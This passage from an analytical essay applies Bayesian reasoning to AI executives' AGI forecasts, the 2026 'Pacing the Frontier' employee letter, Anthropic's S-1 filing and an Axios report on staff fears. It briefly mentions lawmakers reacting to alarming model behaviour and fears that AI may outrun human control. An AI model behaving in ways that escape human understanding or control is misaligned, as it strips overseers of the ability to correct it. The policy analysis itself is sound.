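Now suppose that the executive says something that hurts the company, and that the chance of hearing it is 50% if AGI is coming and 10% if it isn't. The official's probability rises to

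(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%.

An official can also learn from an executive's silence. Using the first pair of figures, if an executive has strong reasons to promise AGI but doesn't, the official should lower their probability from 20% to about 6%.

An official should treat five executives making the first claim as five separate pieces of evidence only if each would have gone wrong independently of the others. In that case each would multiply the odds by 1.5, and together they would raise a 20% estimate to about 65%. But if all five are extrapolating from the same scaling graphs, the last four add little, and the official should stay close to 27%, the estimate after one claim. The European Commission encouraged the mistake of counting such claims as independent when it listed three chief executives in support of von der Leyen's forecast.

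The result also depends heavily on whether the statement is against the company's interest. A warning that AI is becoming dangerously powerful may deter some customers and attract others. If companies would issue such a warning 30% of the time when AGI wasn't coming, instead of 10%, the official's probability would rise to only 29%, instead of 56%. Much of the disagreement about whether to believe developers' warnings is about how often companies would issue them even if AGI weren't coming.

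### Staff who resign or sign letters

A resignation is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right about AI. *The State of AI* discusses a resignation from Anthropic before the company went public, and points out that a lab that recruits people worried about extinction will occasionally lose one over that worry. Such a resignation should therefore surprise an official less than one from a company that hires people without that worry.

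Signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026, was a smaller sacrifice. The letter said that the leading companies believed they were on the verge of automating AI research, according to The Decoder. It warned that AI's capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

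The text doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

A list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some of them presumably thought signing could harm their careers. But signing can't have been very risky at Anthropic, where Amodei and several other founders signed, or at OpenAI, which Altman says helped shape the wording and whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed.

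Colleagues see the same models and talk to each other, so the signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent forecasts would be. But the signers work at several competing companies, whose staff see different unreleased models, so their signatures are stronger evidence than the same number from one company. Most outsiders couldn't see how close these companies were to automating research, so the letter gave officials some information about timelines that the 2023 extinction statement had not.

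### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a document describing its business, and investors can sue if the document is misleading or omits important facts. Anthropic is therefore more accountable for what it says in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, than for what it says in an interview or a submission to the White House.

In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning is less impressive given the threat of lawsuits. Shareholders can sue over a danger that a company failed to mention, but hardly over one that never materialised, so lawyers tend to include everything. Anthropic's section on risks runs to about 69,800 words,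 compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But other companies' lawyers are just as cautious, and according to Mills, no company in modern history had gone so far.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger of AI in its filing. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. One would expect this of a company addressing investors, and it suggests that Anthropic didn't think talk of extinction was good advertising, at least to them.

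The prospectus is more useful for what Anthropic disclosed about its present operations. Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If that were exaggerated, investors could sue the company for misleading them. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as recursive self-improvement, with Anthropic claiming that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. On that reading, Anthropic was telling investors, at legal risk, that its business depended on the same development as Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts.

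Anthropic had also made about $750 billion in computing commitments, and some of its agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. These commitments are strong evidence that its executives expect demand for AI to grow enormously, though they could expect that without expecting AGI. The commitments also give the company a much stronger reason to keep others optimistic.

### Pacing and the charge of regulatory capture

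One theory is that developers exaggerate how powerful AI will soon be so that governments will impose licences and tests that small rivals can't afford. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written to suit itself. The strongest evidence for the theory is Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency, which OpenAI could have coped with far more easily than a new company could.

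But the licensing proposal would have applied to OpenAI first and spared companies whose models were below the threshold. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had made a bolder public forecast of AGI and faced a cheap Chinese competitor, DeepSeek. A company seeking regulatory capture would have cited both as reasons for licensing, but OpenAI dropped the idea and asked for less regulation. It seems more likely that OpenAI used a short timeline to support whatever it wanted from the government at the time.

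The pacing proposals of 2026 are harder to judge. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares. Amodei had published an essay on pacing by September. In November Altman called Pachocki's proposal for industry-wide limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. At the end of that month, The Next Web reported, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability.

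A slowdown would cost both companies revenue, and investors had paid for fast growth. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will not slow development on its own. A company that offers to slow down if everyone else does loses no revenue until the others agree, and an agreement could help the leading companies by making it harder for others to catch up. The companies therefore risk less by making these calls than it seems, and an official should probably treat the calls more like the 30% case than the 10% one.

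Some lawmakers took up the idea quickly. On a page dated 4 September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They thought coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The phrase came from developers, but the lawmakers were reacting to what they described as alarming behaviour by models, and they had passed their laws before writing the letter.

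### Whether private and public statements agree

When developers are accused of exaggeration, their defenders reply that people at these companies say the same things in private. The best recent evidence is *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models entirely.

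Employees' private concerns matched their employers' public warnings and went further. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers and other staff feared that executives would choose profits over safety. If the public warnings were mainly marketing, employees should have been calmer in private than their employers were in public. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied that they were prepared to slow down. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

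The report is a limited test of sincerity. People who contact or agree to talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues. The sources also talked mostly about control rather than dates, and Mills notes that even the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The report confirms that many staff believe progress is very fast, but it doesn't show that Altman or Amodei privately expects AGI in the year he has given to governments.

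Testing that would require documents that executives didn't expect outsiders to read, like Kevin Scott's 2019 email to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates. A company that sincerely expects AGI by a given year should have internal plans, such as budgets, hiring targets and security upgrades, that would make little sense if it expected AGI later. Congress could subpoena such plans and compare them with the companies' public forecasts.
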